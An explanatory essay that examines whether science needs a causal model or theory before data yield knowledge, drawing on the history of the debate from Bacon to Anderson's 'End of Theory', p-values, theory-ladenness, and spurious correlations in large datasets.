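# Does Science Need a Causal Model Before Data Can Yield Knowledge?

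## What is the dispute about?

Philosophers, statisticians and working scientists have disagreed for about four centuries over how valuable observations are without an explanation. Some hold that data analysed without a causal hypothesis yield only a collection of facts, while others hold that a reliable finding is science whether or not anyone can explain it. The disagreement tends to intensify when data become cheaper to collect, as it did in 2008, when a magazine editor declared that very large datasets had made theory unnecessary.

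Suppose researchers ask several thousand adults about their pets, among other things, and measure their blood pressure. They find that cat owners have lower blood pressure than the others, with p = 0.01. Nobody predicted this, and nobody offers an explanation. The dispute is about whether such a finding is science.

The answers and the blood pressure readings are the data. A hypothesis is a statement that data could count for or against, such as "cat owners have lower blood pressure". The researchers also rely on background assumptions, which are things they take for granted about instruments, categories and methods while studying something else. For example, they assume that the cuff measures pressure in the arteries and that people know whether they own a cat. They lack an explanatory theory, which would explain why a phenomenon occurs rather than just describe it.

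They also lack a causal model. A causal model states which variables influence which, definitely enough that one can work out what would happen if somebody changed one of them from outside. Here are two, each with three variables:

```
Model A:   cat ownership  →  calmness  →  lower blood pressure

Model B:   cat ownership  ←  calmness  →  lower blood pressure
```

In Model A, living with a cat calms people, and calm lowers their blood pressure. In Model B, calm people are more likely to take in a cat, and calm lowers their blood pressure whether or not they have one. Calmness in Model B is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Baker (2022), in *Data, Knowledge, and Theory*, gives the medical example of obesity, which affects both exercise and cancer, so anyone estimating the effect of exercise on cancer has to account for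 it.

Either model would produce the survey's result, but they predict different results from an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. If researchers gave cats to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, Model A predicts that the recipients' blood pressure would fall, while Model B predicts no change. Interventions are usually written as do(X = x), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that fitting data cannot by itself answer questions about interventions.

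### What the p-value measures

The survey's "p = 0.01" is a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. The null hypothesis is the one a statistical test tries to reject. Suppose a coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses, and the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 61 or more heads in about 1.8% of runs of 100 tosses, and 39 or fewer just as often, so the two-sided p-value, which counts results this lopsided in either direction, is about 0.035. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a chosen threshold, commonly 0.05. By that standard, 61 heads is significant but 60 heads, with a p-value of 0.057, is not.

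The 0.035 is not the probability that the coin is fair, which depends on where the coin came from. Suppose one coin in a thousand is bent so that it lands heads 61% of the time, and the rest are fair. If a coin picked at random gives 61 heads, it is still about 99% likely to be fair, because although a bent coin is about eleven times as likely to give that result, there are 999 fair coins for every bent one.

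In the cat survey, the null hypothesis is that owners and non-owners have the same average blood pressure. The p-value of 0.01 is some evidence against that hypothesis, but it isn't evidence for Model A over Model B, because the difference is real under both models.

### Four claims

Someone who refuses to call the cat finding science could have several different objections in mind. Four claims run through the dispute:

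- **Claim 1:** No one can collect or analyse data without some prior theory.
- **Claim 2:** Data alone cannot establish what causes what.
- **Claim 3:** A finding without a causal explanation is a collected fact, not scientific knowledge.
- **Claim 4:** With enough data, correlations suffice and science can do without theory.

Claim 1 is about observation, and Charles Darwin and the philosopher Karl Popper both defended versions of it. Claim 2 is about inference, Claim 3 is about what counts as knowledge, and Claim 4 is about how science can advance.

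A person can accept Claims 1 and 2 and reject Claim 3. She can grant that the survey rested on assumptions about cuffs and questionnaires, and that it cannot distinguish Model A from Model B, but still think scientists have learned something if the difference shows up again in new surveys. Baker, a biostatistician at the US National Cancer Institute, comes close to this position. He warns that an unobserved confounder can spoil any causal conclusion from observational data, but he counts image-reading algorithms that predict well, by means no human can interpret, as an "unusual but useful form of scientific knowledge".

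Other combinations are also consistent. Someone might deny Claim 2, believing that a good enough algorithm could infer causes from the data, and still refuse to call the cat finding knowledge until the algorithm has done so. One can also reject Claim 3 without accepting Claim 4, by holding that unexplained findings count as knowledge but that science needs theories too. Claims 3 and 4 contradict each other. Whether Claim 4 also contradicts Claim 1 depends on what "theory" means, because a scientist who does without explanatory theories still has background assumptions. Much of the dispute comes from people who establish one of these claims and think they have established another.

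### From Bacon to stamp collecting

While scholars of his day reasoned from accepted authorities, Francis Bacon argued in his *Novum Organum* (1620) that investigators should start from data. They should propose a modest generalization, check it against many more cases, and only then propose a slightly broader one. Later writers portrayed him as advocating fact-gathering without ideas, which historians now regard as unfair. But he gave no clear rule for arriving at the generalizations, and without one an investigator could go on collecting observations forever.

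Around 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell addressed that gap, arguing that investigators have to contribute an idea that unites the facts and is not present in them. In his view, Johannes Kepler contributed the ellipse that united a table of positions for Mars. John Stuart Mill replied that the ellipse was in the facts and that Kepler had merely described it. Mill thought the real task of induction was to find causes, and he offered five methods for doing so by comparing cases. Under one of these methods, if two cases are alike in every respect but one, and an effect occurs in only one of them, the respect in which they differ is the cause or part of it. The survey of cat owners does not meet this condition, because cat owners differ from other people in other respects too. Whewell and Mill both wanted to find causes, and they disagreed about something close to Claim 1.

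Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, did not. In the 1911 edition of *The Grammar of Science* he called cause and effect a "fetish" of modern science. He held that a scientific law is an economical summary of sequences of perceptions, and that the ultimate description of how two things are related is a contingency table, a grid that counts how often each value of one goes with each value of the other. For the cats it would have four cells: owners and non-owners, with high and with low blood pressure. *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that the founders of the field deliberately made correlation easy to mistake for causation. Pearson's own conduct complicates that charge. Also in 1911 he published *The Fight Against Tuberculosis and the Death-rate from Phthisis*, a pamphlet against doctors who credited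 sanatoria and sanitary measures with the fall in tuberculosis deaths. According to the Legacies of Eugenics project, he accused them of confusing "association with causation". So Pearson gave the warning behind Claim 2 while rejecting Claim 3.

The best-known line on the other side is from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1902 that scientists build with facts as masons build with stones, but that a mere heap of either is not yet a building. Although this sounds like Claim 3, Poincaré thought the heap lacked generalization, which scientists need in order to predict. He thought the fact that King John once passed this way was useless to a physicist, since the king will not pass again. He was relaxed about hidden causes and thought it didn't matter whether the ether in Augustin Fresnel's theory of light existed, as long as the equations kept predicting what light would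 do. If the cat finding held up in new samples, it would meet his standard without an explanation.

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, supposedly expressed the contempt for mere collecting more bluntly when he said that all science is either physics or stamp collecting. Today in Science History could trace the remark only to books of 1939 and 1962, both published after his death. *Mapping a spectrum of developments*, in Chemistry World, rejected it as a false dichotomy because physicists too have had to gather large amounts of seemingly pointless data. The physicist Chad Orzel answered that stamp collecting is an essential step towards understanding, citing Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as his chief example. A believer in Claim 3 could accept this defence, because the data still get their value from the theory that comes later. Economists had the same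 argument in the 1940s, when Tjalling Koopmans attacked colleagues for measuring business cycles without a theory of them.

### "The End of Theory"

The most famous statement of claim 4 is Chris Anderson's *The End of Theory*, published in June 2008. Anderson, a physicist by training who had worked at the journals *Nature* and *Science*, was editor-in-chief of the technology magazine *Wired*. He started from the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Anderson argued that scientists had put up with wrong models because they had nothing better, and that Google now had something better. Its search engine ranked pages by the statistics of incoming links, without analyzing what the pages meant or why one was better than another. Its translation software worked without a theory of the languages.

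Anderson also argued that the older method was becoming less effective. Physicists could no longer afford the experiments that would test their theories, and biologists kept finding that genes behave less simply than the textbook scheme of dominant and recessive. His scientific example was the geneticist J. Craig Venter, who used fast sequencing machines and computers to read the DNA in whole samples of seawater, and later of air. Venter found thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms. He could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived, only that each had a DNA sequence unlike any other in the database. "Correlation is enough," Anderson concluded, and science could advance without "any mechanistic explanation at all".

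The examples support less than that. Google needed to find pages that satisfied its users, and a ranking can find them without anyone knowing why a page is good. Venter's result is a better example, since finding new organisms is plainly science and he explained nothing about them. But inferring a new species from an unfamiliar sequence depends on what biologists already believe about how species and their DNA diverge.

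Within days, Cosma Shalizi (2008) generalized this objection in *Chris Anderson: Aware of All Statistical Traditions* by quoting the machine-learning researcher Fernando Pereira. Pereira wrote that without constraints on which hypotheses to consider, an algorithm will "just memorize the experimental data", and that the constraints have to come from scientific theories. Shalizi, a statistician, added that particle physicists had been handling petabytes (millions of gigabytes) for years, and that theory seemed to matter more in their field, not less. The Large Hadron Collider, then about to start up, shows why. Carroll (2008) wrote in *What Good is a Theory?* that it would generate about 10 petabytes a second and store about 15 a year, so physicists had to decide beforehand which collisions were worth keeping.

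Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called this "a silly statement" that he had never made, and reported that Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig's actual point had been that if a model will be wrong anyway, one may as well have a computer learn it quickly from data. He also gave the example of a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses. One may predict heads on the next toss with a probability of 51.3%, but only by assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on coins. These background assumptions don't explain why the coin falls as it does. Norvig and Pereira make a good case for Claim 1, but they neither strengthen nor weaken Claim 3.

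*The End of Theory? Not Likely* (2008), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gave a different reply. Anderson had written that scientists distrust correlations because they might be coincidences, which makes more data seem like the solution. The post agreed that enough data can rule out coincidence, but argued that coincidence was never the main problem. Suppose people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle. Or people in poor health, who have weak muscles, may dislike spinach, and it may even harm them. Or a single syndrome may cause both the weakness and the dislike. Advice to eat more spinach is good in the first case and possibly dangerous in the second. In a real case that Baker describes, observational studies had suggested that beta-carotene supplements could prevent cancer, but lung cancer became more common among male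 smokers who were given them in a randomized trial.

Even the concession about coincidence may be too generous. Succi and Coveney (2018) point out in *Big Data* that the error of an average shrinks as 1/√N with N observations only if the observations are independent and their variance is finite. Under that rule, halving the error takes four times the data. In turbulence or financial markets, one event affects the next, extreme events are common, and some of the statistics needed to describe them converge far more slowly. In one of Succi and Coveney's examples, halving the error takes 256 times the data.

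For some purposes, a correlation is enough. Integral Options' *Edge 248* (2008) reprints a reply by the media critic Douglas Rushkoff, who had watched market researchers in the 2004 US presidential election pick out likely swing voters by whether they owned a dog or a cat and whether their car had two doors or four, a practice he found sinister. A campaign can use such correlations to decide whom to telephone, but it would need a causal model to predict whether changing what people own would change their votes. In the same collection, the writer Kevin Kelly took the moderate view that Anderson had found one additional tool for science, and the computer designer Danny Hillis said that looking for patterns first and making models afterwards was not new.

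Only Carroll, a physicist, based his reply on something like Claim 3. He wrote that theory is understanding, and that understanding the world is what science is about. In his example, Kepler found three simple laws in the data on planetary motion, and Isaac Newton later derived them from his theory of gravity, which made it possible to say what was going on. But Carroll also called Kepler's laws a major advance in astronomy. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Claim 3, which would make the laws only collected facts until Newton published his theory in 1687.

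## Can anyone collect or analyse data without a theory?

Claim 1 says no, and the argument for it is short:

1. Nobody can record everything.
2. Anyone who records some things and not others needs a standard of relevance.
3. A standard of relevance is a hypothesis.
4. So nobody can collect data without a hypothesis.

Few people would dispute lines 1 and 2. Line 3 is more doubtful because it is true only if "hypothesis" is defined broadly, and how broad a definition is acceptable is open to question.

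Darwin made a version of this argument in his letter *To Henry Fawcett* of 18 September 1861, writing that an observation must be "for or against some view" to be of any service. Fawcett, an economist, had just defended the method of the *Origin* at a scientific meeting in Manchester, where the naturalist Edwin Lankester had apparently regretted that Darwin had not published facts alone. This amused Darwin. He recalled that thirty years earlier people had said geologists should only observe and not theorise, and somebody had remarked that a man might as well go into a gravel pit, count the pebbles and describe their colours.

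That is weaker than Claim 1, because the man in the gravel pit does collect data. Darwin's complaint is that nobody can use them. The editors' notes to the letter give a good example. Hermann Trautschold, who worked on fossils near Moscow, had known for years that many of them were intermediate between one species and another, but he attached no value to the specimens until he read the *Origin* in German. The theory gave him a reason to care about fossils he had already noticed.

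In *Science as Falsification*, Popper recalled opening a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper concluded that observation always needs a chosen object, a task, an interest or a problem. Observation also needs words for describing things, and those words depend on a point of view, because two things are alike only in some respects and somebody has to decide which respects count.

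But an object and a task don't amount to a hypothesis. A student told to watch the pigeons outside the window has both, but has no statement that the pigeons' behaviour could count against. Popper avoided this problem by using "hypothesis" very broadly. He held that an earlier kind of hypothesis precedes any observation, and he traced these hypotheses back to inborn expectations, such as a newborn baby's "expectation" of being fed. If those expectations count as theories, Claim 1 is true of everyone who has ever looked at anything, so it gives no reason to think less of the cat survey than of any other research.

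The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Scientific Inquiry*, defended line 3 more carefully. He argued against what he called narrow inductivism, the view that an ideal scientist would first record all the facts without selecting any, then classify them without using hypotheses, and only then generalize. He pointed out that the first step would never end, since the facts include the distance of every grain of sand from the centre of the moon. Asking only for the facts relevant to some problem doesn't help either. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis was trying to find out why childbed fever killed more women in one maternity division of the Vienna General Hospital than in the other. While he suspected that a priest's bell was frightening the patients, it made sense to send the priest round another way and see what happened. Once he suspected that doctors were carrying infectious matter from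 the autopsy room, the state of their hands became relevant and the bell no longer was. Hempel concluded that a finding is relevant to a hypothesis, never to a problem as such, and that it is relevant if the hypothesis implies either that it will occur or that it won't.

This is a good account of testing, but Semmelweis had data before he had a hypothesis to test. In 1844, 8.2% of the mothers in the first division died of the fever, against 2.3% in the second. Anyone can compile such figures by asking how many women die in each division, and that question is not a hypothesis that data could count against. A category can guide collection equally well, as when an astronomer photographs everything above a certain brightness in one patch of sky. A defender of Hempel could reply that people count deaths by division because they already suspect that the division matters. That is often true, but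 a hospital might also count that way because each division keeps its own register, and the figures would be just as good.

Hempel himself mentions the US Census Bureau, whose staff try to record facts that may bear on hypotheses nobody has proposed yet. They do collect data without a hypothesis, but the drawback is that social scientists who use the records sometimes find that the variable they most need is missing.

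### What theory does to data

Philosophers call data theory-laden when their use as evidence depends on theoretical assumptions, and all data are theory-laden in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer reading, which supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if thermometers of that kind, used in that way, respond to temperature. If they don't, the reading is worthless as evidence, whether or not the person using the thermometer has ever thought about that assumption.

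The worry is that people's theories determine what they see. To study how drops splash on a hard surface, Arthur Worthington lit them with a flash in 1875 and drew the image left in his eye. He drew neat, symmetrical splashes. When he switched to photography in 1894, the splashes came out ragged. He went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some ragged splashes at the time but dismissed them as accidents.

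Worthington corrected his mistake with a camera, and scientists can often separate data from the collector's theory. Joseph Priestley thought burning things release a substance called phlogiston. He tested samples of gas by running them into a tube over water, adding nitric oxide and noting how far the water level changed, which he took as a measure of phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier learned the test from him and came to believe it measured oxygen, but went on reporting the same water levels. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses to predict the future, and geophysicists have used their records to work out how the Earth's day has lengthened. The geophysicists have to assume that the astrologers could recognise and date an eclipse, but they don't have to accept astrology.

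### The gorilla in the data

A hypothesis that directs attention towards some data can also direct it away from others. The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested this on students. They invented a dataset giving the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, with men and women in separate files. They asked one group of students to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. They also asked this group whether it could conclude anything else, while they asked the other group only what it concluded from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index saw a picture of a gorilla waving, but students could test all three hypotheses without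 plotting the data.

Students without hypotheses found the gorilla more often (odds ratio 4.8, P = 0.034, N = 33). Their odds of finding it, meaning the number who did divided by the number who didn't, were 4.8 times those of the other group. Yanai and Lercher described them as almost five times more likely to find it, which overstates the result. If 25% of students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of those without had, which is roughly two and a half times the share.

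The evidence is weak. If one or two of the 33 students had behaved differently, the p-value could have risen above 0.05. The students with hypotheses also had three calculations to do, so they may have had less time or patience to explore the data. And Yanai and Lercher got their result by testing a hypothesis, that having a hypothesis makes people overlook other things in the data. They then explored their own data and noticed that students with hypotheses seemed more likely to give up, though the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21, N = 44).

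Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) replied in the same journal, *Genome Biology*, with *The data-hypothesis relationship*, and remarked on the irony. They thought the gorilla a poor stand-in for a discovery. It has nothing to do with health, just as a gorilla-shaped cloud has nothing to do with meteorology, and everyone recognises a gorilla on sight, which is not how people recognise a new scientific fact. Their main objection was that exploration without hypotheses is impossible. A fishing expedition needs a net, and whoever chooses the net has some idea of what it might catch. They called such ideas "proto-hypotheses", a term that included hunches, questions and the assumptions behind statistical tools. Their best example was the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Physicists had built extremely sensitive detectors because theory predicted the waves, and they searched the output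 for the waveforms they expected from theory.

In *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher answered that the gorilla was only a way of telling who had plotted the data, which also reveals clusters and outliers in real research. They accused the critics who raised proto-hypotheses of changing the meaning of "hypothesis". In their view, a hypothesis is an idea that one sets out to test, and everything else a scientist knows or expects is background, which they had already said explorers need plenty of. If every expectation counted as a hypothesis, no conscious activity would be free of hypotheses.

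Yanai and Lercher also had an example from the career of one of their critics, the physiologist Denis Noble. In 1979, colleagues of his, including Susan Noble and Dario DiFrancesco, recorded an electric current in the heart that behaved so strangely that the laboratory called it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher wrote that nobody had set out to test for it, and that the surprise led to the new theory of heart rhythm that Noble and DiFrancesco published in 1985. In *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) replied that the current was funny only by the standards of a 1975 mathematical model. The model implied that the current would change direction when experimenters made the inside of the cell more negative, but it didn't. Many other currents in living cells don't change direction either, so nobody would have been surprised without the model.

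Felin and colleagues are right that the physiologists studying the heart had a definite theory and noticed the anomaly because of it. But that doesn't show that every discovery needs such a theory. Yanai and Lercher pointed out that a student needed only some notion of what a gorilla looks like to find the gorilla. Both sides agree that researchers bring expectations to the data they explore, and much of their remaining disagreement is about whether to call those expectations hypotheses.

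### Experiments that explore

Historians of science have found the same pattern in laboratories. In 1997 Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian each described "exploratory experimentation", in which researchers vary one condition after another to see what makes a difference, without trying to test a theory. In *Exploratives Experimentieren*, Steinle complained that Popper had given the theory of experiment just two paragraphs of his main book and had treated experiments only as a way to answer theoretical questions.

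Steinle's counterexample is the French experimenter Charles Dufay, who in the 1730s rubbed practically every material he could get to see whether it became electric. According to *Sparks and Lightning*, an encyclopedia article, he found that nearly all did, except metals and materials too soft or fluid to rub. He also found that gold leaf electrified by rubbed glass moved away from the glass but towards rubbed copal, a resin. Dufay proposed that there were two electricities, which he called vitreous and resinous, and that bodies with the same kind repel each other while bodies with opposite kinds attract.

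He already knew from the English experimenter Stephen Gray that some materials conduct electricity and others don't, and he had materials already sorted into glasses, resins and metals. But he didn't need to know what electricity is to run any of the experiments, and they led him to distinguish vitreous from resinous electricity. So researchers need some categories to begin exploring, but they can also get new ones by doing it.

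Steinle says such experiments presuppose classifications and empirical rules, but no theory about hidden entities. The philosopher Laura Franklin says they draw on background knowledge, but not on a theory of the particular thing under study. Similarly, geneticists may search whole genomes with a great deal of knowledge about DNA but no hypothesis about which part of it matters.

### What goes into an algorithm

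A computer might be able to analyse data without theory even if people can't. Several philosophers answered Anderson's "end of theory" by saying that all science is theory-laden. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch agrees in *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, but he finds this answer too general and asks which theory a particular method needs. One of his examples is the classification tree, an algorithm that sorts cases by applying a series of tests to them.

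Suppose 100 people take part in a survey, 50 of them have high blood pressure, and the algorithm has to find a rule that picks those 50 out. It measures the uncertainty in a group by its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of the group with high blood pressure. H is 1 when the group is evenly split and 0 when everyone in it is the same. The algorithm tries splitting the people by each variable in turn and chooses the split that leaves the lowest average entropy:

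| Split | People with high blood pressure | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Over 60 / 60 or under | 40 of 50 / 10 of 50 | 0.72 |
| Cat / no cat | 20 of 50 / 30 of 50 | 0.97 |

It therefore splits by age first, then repeats the process within each age group until it has classified everyone correctly or run out of variables. The result is a rule such as "high if over 60 and without a cat, or if 60 or under and a smoker".

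The algorithm starts with no assumptions about whether or how age affects blood pressure. In Pietsch's terms, the method is free of *internal* theory, meaning assumptions about how the variables under study are connected. But it needs *external* theory to frame the problem. He argues that the tree can find the real causes only if researchers have reason to think that they have measured all the variables that might matter, that other relevant conditions stayed the same throughout, that their categories suit the problem, and that the data cover all the relevant combinations. For example, the tree cannot split cat owners by calmness if nobody asked them how calm they were.

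Pietsch's distinction is not quite as sharp as it looks, because a learning algorithm also has to favour some patterns over others. Suppose each person answers three yes-or-no questions, which makes eight possible types of person, and everyone of the same type has the same result, either high or low. If the data cover six of the types, four different rules fit them perfectly, because each of the two missing types could be high or low. For either missing type, two of the rules predict high and two predict low, so an algorithm with no preference among them could do no better than chance.

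A classification tree tends to split on variables that are informative on their own, so it can miss variables that are informative only in combination. For example, a hallway light with a switch at each end may be on only when one switch is up and the other is down. Knowing the position of one switch then doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, so neither switch looks like a better first split than an irrelevant variable such as the day of the week.

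Popper considered a machine that learns laws from sequences of coloured counters. He had no doubt that someone could build one, but pointed out that its builders would have to decide what it should treat as similar and what kinds of law it could find. Hempel made the same point about drawing a curve through measurements of a copper rod's length at different temperatures. Anyone who draws the curve assumes that the length depends on temperature alone. The same procedure fails for a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston, because the volume also depends on the pressure.

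Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), unlike Pereira, argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that such preferences mostly don't have to come from scientific theories. They compare machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. Epidemiologists write the equations from what they know about how infections spread, and use data only to estimate two rates. Builders of machine-learning models, by contrast, choose an algorithm largely by the type of data, such as images or text, and may use the same algorithm in medicine and in finance. Early programs for telling cancer-causing mutations from harmless ones produced a score between 0 and 1, and programmers usually chose the cut-off for technical rather than biological reasons.

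Termine and colleagues accept that scientists need biology to use such a program, and that some biology may enter through the data. In the cancer case it surely did, since somebody had to decide which mutations in the training examples counted as cancer-causing. But they are right that a preference for certain mathematical patterns need not be a belief about cancer. It is a background assumption that can be wrong for a given problem, as with the hallway light, without being a theory about any particular subject.

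People therefore need some background assumptions to collect or analyse data: categories, trust in their instruments and, if they want to go beyond the cases they have seen, a preference for some patterns over others. Some of these assumptions are causal. A blood pressure cuff is useful only because the pressure in the artery affects the reading. Pietsch's conditions are also partly causal, since the variables that "might matter" are the possible causes, but he needs them because he wants the tree to find causes. Someone who only wants to predict which people have high blood pressure can let the tree split by cat ownership, and the prediction may hold up among similar people even if calmness explains both, as in Model B. The researchers in the cat survey did not need to assume anything about how cats affect people, although they did have to assume something about how arteries affect cuffs.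 Anyone who denies that they learned something therefore needs a different argument from Claim 1.

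## What does a statistically significant result show if no theory predicted it?

Even if the researchers measured and calculated everything correctly, the cat finding could be worthless. The difference in the sample may have arisen by chance, and cat owners in general may have the same blood pressure as everyone else. Or the difference may be real but trivial, because almost any two groups of people differ a little in almost everything. More data protect against chance but also turn up more trivial differences.

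### How often is a significant finding true?

Suppose researchers measure 100 unrelated variables. They can test 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so they can expect about 248 significant correlations, all of them false. The cat survey included questions about pets "among other things". If it had 40 separate questions, none related to blood pressure, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one difference with p = 0.01 or less.

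How far to believe a significant finding therefore depends on how many of the hypotheses people test are true. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

posterior odds = prior odds × power / threshold.

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after a significant result. Power is the probability of a significant result if the hypothesis is true. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds by 16. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the posterior odds are 16 to 9, so 64% of significant findings are true. The same figures come from counting what happens to 1,000 hypotheses:

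| True hypotheses | Significant and true | Significant but false | Share of significant findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

John Ioannidis made this kind of calculation famous in 2005 with *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*.

A theory with a good record of predictions can move a hypothesis up the table. If half of a theory's earlier predictions about blood pressure have turned out to be true, its next one starts at even odds, while a pair of variables picked blindly from a questionnaire may start at 1 to 99. A theory that has predicted no better than guessing leaves the odds unchanged. So does a theory that can explain any result. If the researchers would have explained high blood pressure in cat owners by saying that cats wake people at night, their explanation based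 on calmness is no reason to expect low blood pressure.

A theory can also make people too confident. In *No guru, no method, no teacher, Just you and I and nature* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of the sociologist Satoshi Kanazawa, who published claims about the sex ratio of people's children from samples of about 3,000. Those samples were far too small to detect any plausible effect. Gelman thinks Kanazawa's attachment to a theory kept him going when he should have quit.

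The prior odds also don't have to come from a theory, because the rule works the same way whatever their source. An earlier survey with the same result would raise them too, even if no one could explain it. A hypothesis such as precognition starts with very low odds because it conflicts with so much of what people know.

### Choices made after seeing the data

The multiplier of 16 assumes that a false hypothesis has only a 5% chance of passing. Researchers can easily raise that chance without noticing. They might leave out people who take blood pressure drugs, look at women only, or use the second reading instead of the first. If they try five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The multiplier is then at most 4.4, and if one hypothesis in ten is true, only about a third of the significant findings are true. A single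 analysis can have the same problem if the researcher chose it after looking at the data and would have chosen another had the data come out differently.

Gelman's main example is Brian Wansink, a researcher on eating behaviour at Cornell University. Wansink wrote on his blog that an experiment had "failed", that he had come up with Plans B, C and D, and that a colleague had kept reanalysing the data until they found results that held up. The four resulting papers excluded different data and controlled for different variables. Wansink also said he focused on practical questions instead of theory. Gelman replied that without a theory, or at least a good intuition, researchers are picking possible effects almost at random, and most possible effects are small.

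When measurements are noisy, a significant estimate of a small effect can also be far too large or in the wrong direction. Suppose that owning a cat lowers blood pressure by 1 millimetre of mercury (mmHg), and that a survey estimates the difference with a standard error of 2 mmHg. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 3.9 mmHg from zero, so any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 3.9 times the true effect. About one significant estimate in eleven will be in the wrong direction.

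Honest researchers can also disagree about how to analyse the same data. Wang and colleagues took 1,208 ways of analysing the relationship between red meat and death, based on the choices in published studies, and applied them all to one American health survey. According to *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals*, 435 of the analyses implied that people who ate more red meat were more likely to die, and 773 implied the opposite. A researcher who published only one of these analyses could therefore have reported either result.

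In *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, Austin and colleagues (2006) showed that an unrestricted search can produce significant results by chance. They split the 10.7 million adults of Ontario, Canada, into two random halves. In the first half, they searched 223 common reasons for hospital admission until they had found, for each of the twelve star signs, two diagnoses significantly more common among people born under that sign. They then tested these 24 associations in the other half. Two held up: Leos had more gastrointestinal bleeding, and Sagittarians had more fractures of the upper arm. This is close to the average of 1.2 false positives expected from 24 tests at the 5% level. When Austin and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, neither association was significant.

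The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 4,950 pairs, the threshold would be 0.05 / 4,950, or about 0.00001, which keeps the chance of any false positives at 5% or less. Geneticists who test about a million variants at once use a threshold of 0.00000005 for the same reason.

### Patterns that large datasets must contain

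The computer scientist Cristian Calude and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo (2017) went further in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, where they set out to refute Claim 4 using theorems that guarantee regular patterns in any large enough collection of data. One of these theorems applies to strings of 0s and 1s. A string of eight digits can avoid having three identical digits at equal intervals, as 01100110 does, but a string of nine cannot. Adding a 0 to this example makes the first, fifth and ninth digits match, and adding a 1 makes the third, sixth and ninth match. Any string of 35 digits must contain four identical digits at equal intervals, and any string of 178 must contain five.

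For any chosen size, every sufficiently large dataset contains a pattern of that size, even if the data are random. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it would also appear in randomly generated data, and conclude that most correlations are spurious. This is a good argument against the view that finding a regularity somewhere in a huge dataset is an achievement in itself.

It proves less about the correlations that scientists report. "Most" refers to all possible datasets, nearly all of which are random, whereas real datasets come from a world that is not random. The guaranteed patterns may also involve only a few items picked out of a large collection, while the correlation between cats and blood pressure is calculated from everyone in the survey. The theorems also do not guarantee that a pattern will continue. If somebody tosses a coin to extend the string of nine digits, the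 thirteenth digit is as likely to break the sequence as to continue it, so anyone who collected new data would soon see that the pattern was a fluke.

Calude and Longo's argument also overstates the danger of large datasets. Adding variables creates more chance correlations, but adding people makes them smaller. *Everything Is Correlated*, an online anthology, includes a simulation of 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 observations each. Only about 0.2% of the pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.1 in either direction, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship.

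### Why nearly everything is correlated

In the 1960s the psychologists Paul Meehl and David Lykken cross-tabulated 57,000 Minnesota high school students' answers to questions on topics such as family, leisure activities, religion and college plans. Meehl reported in 1990 that all 105 pairs of 15 variables from this survey were significantly associated, and that 96% of the pairs had p-values below one in a million. He called this background of small correlations the "crud factor".

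Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues (2007), in *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes*, found something similar in a study of 4,286 British women aged 60 to 79. They took 96 characteristics, including diet, education, blood chemistry and illnesses, and tested every pair after adjusting for age:

| Threshold | Significant pairs expected by chance | Significant pairs found (of 4,560) |
|---|---|---|
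| 0.05 | 228 | 2,447 (54%) |
| 0.01 | 46 | 2,036 (45%) |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1,378 (30%) |

Most of the correlations were weak. Among those significant at 0.05, the median strength was 0.08, which means one characteristic accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

They also tested the 96 characteristics against 23 genetic variants in the same women. Of these 2,208 pairs, 120 were significant at the 0.05 level, against 110 expected by chance, so the tests did not produce the excess. Parents pass on their genes more or less at random, but a woman's income, diet, smoking and health all affect one another and share many causes, so they tend to be correlated.

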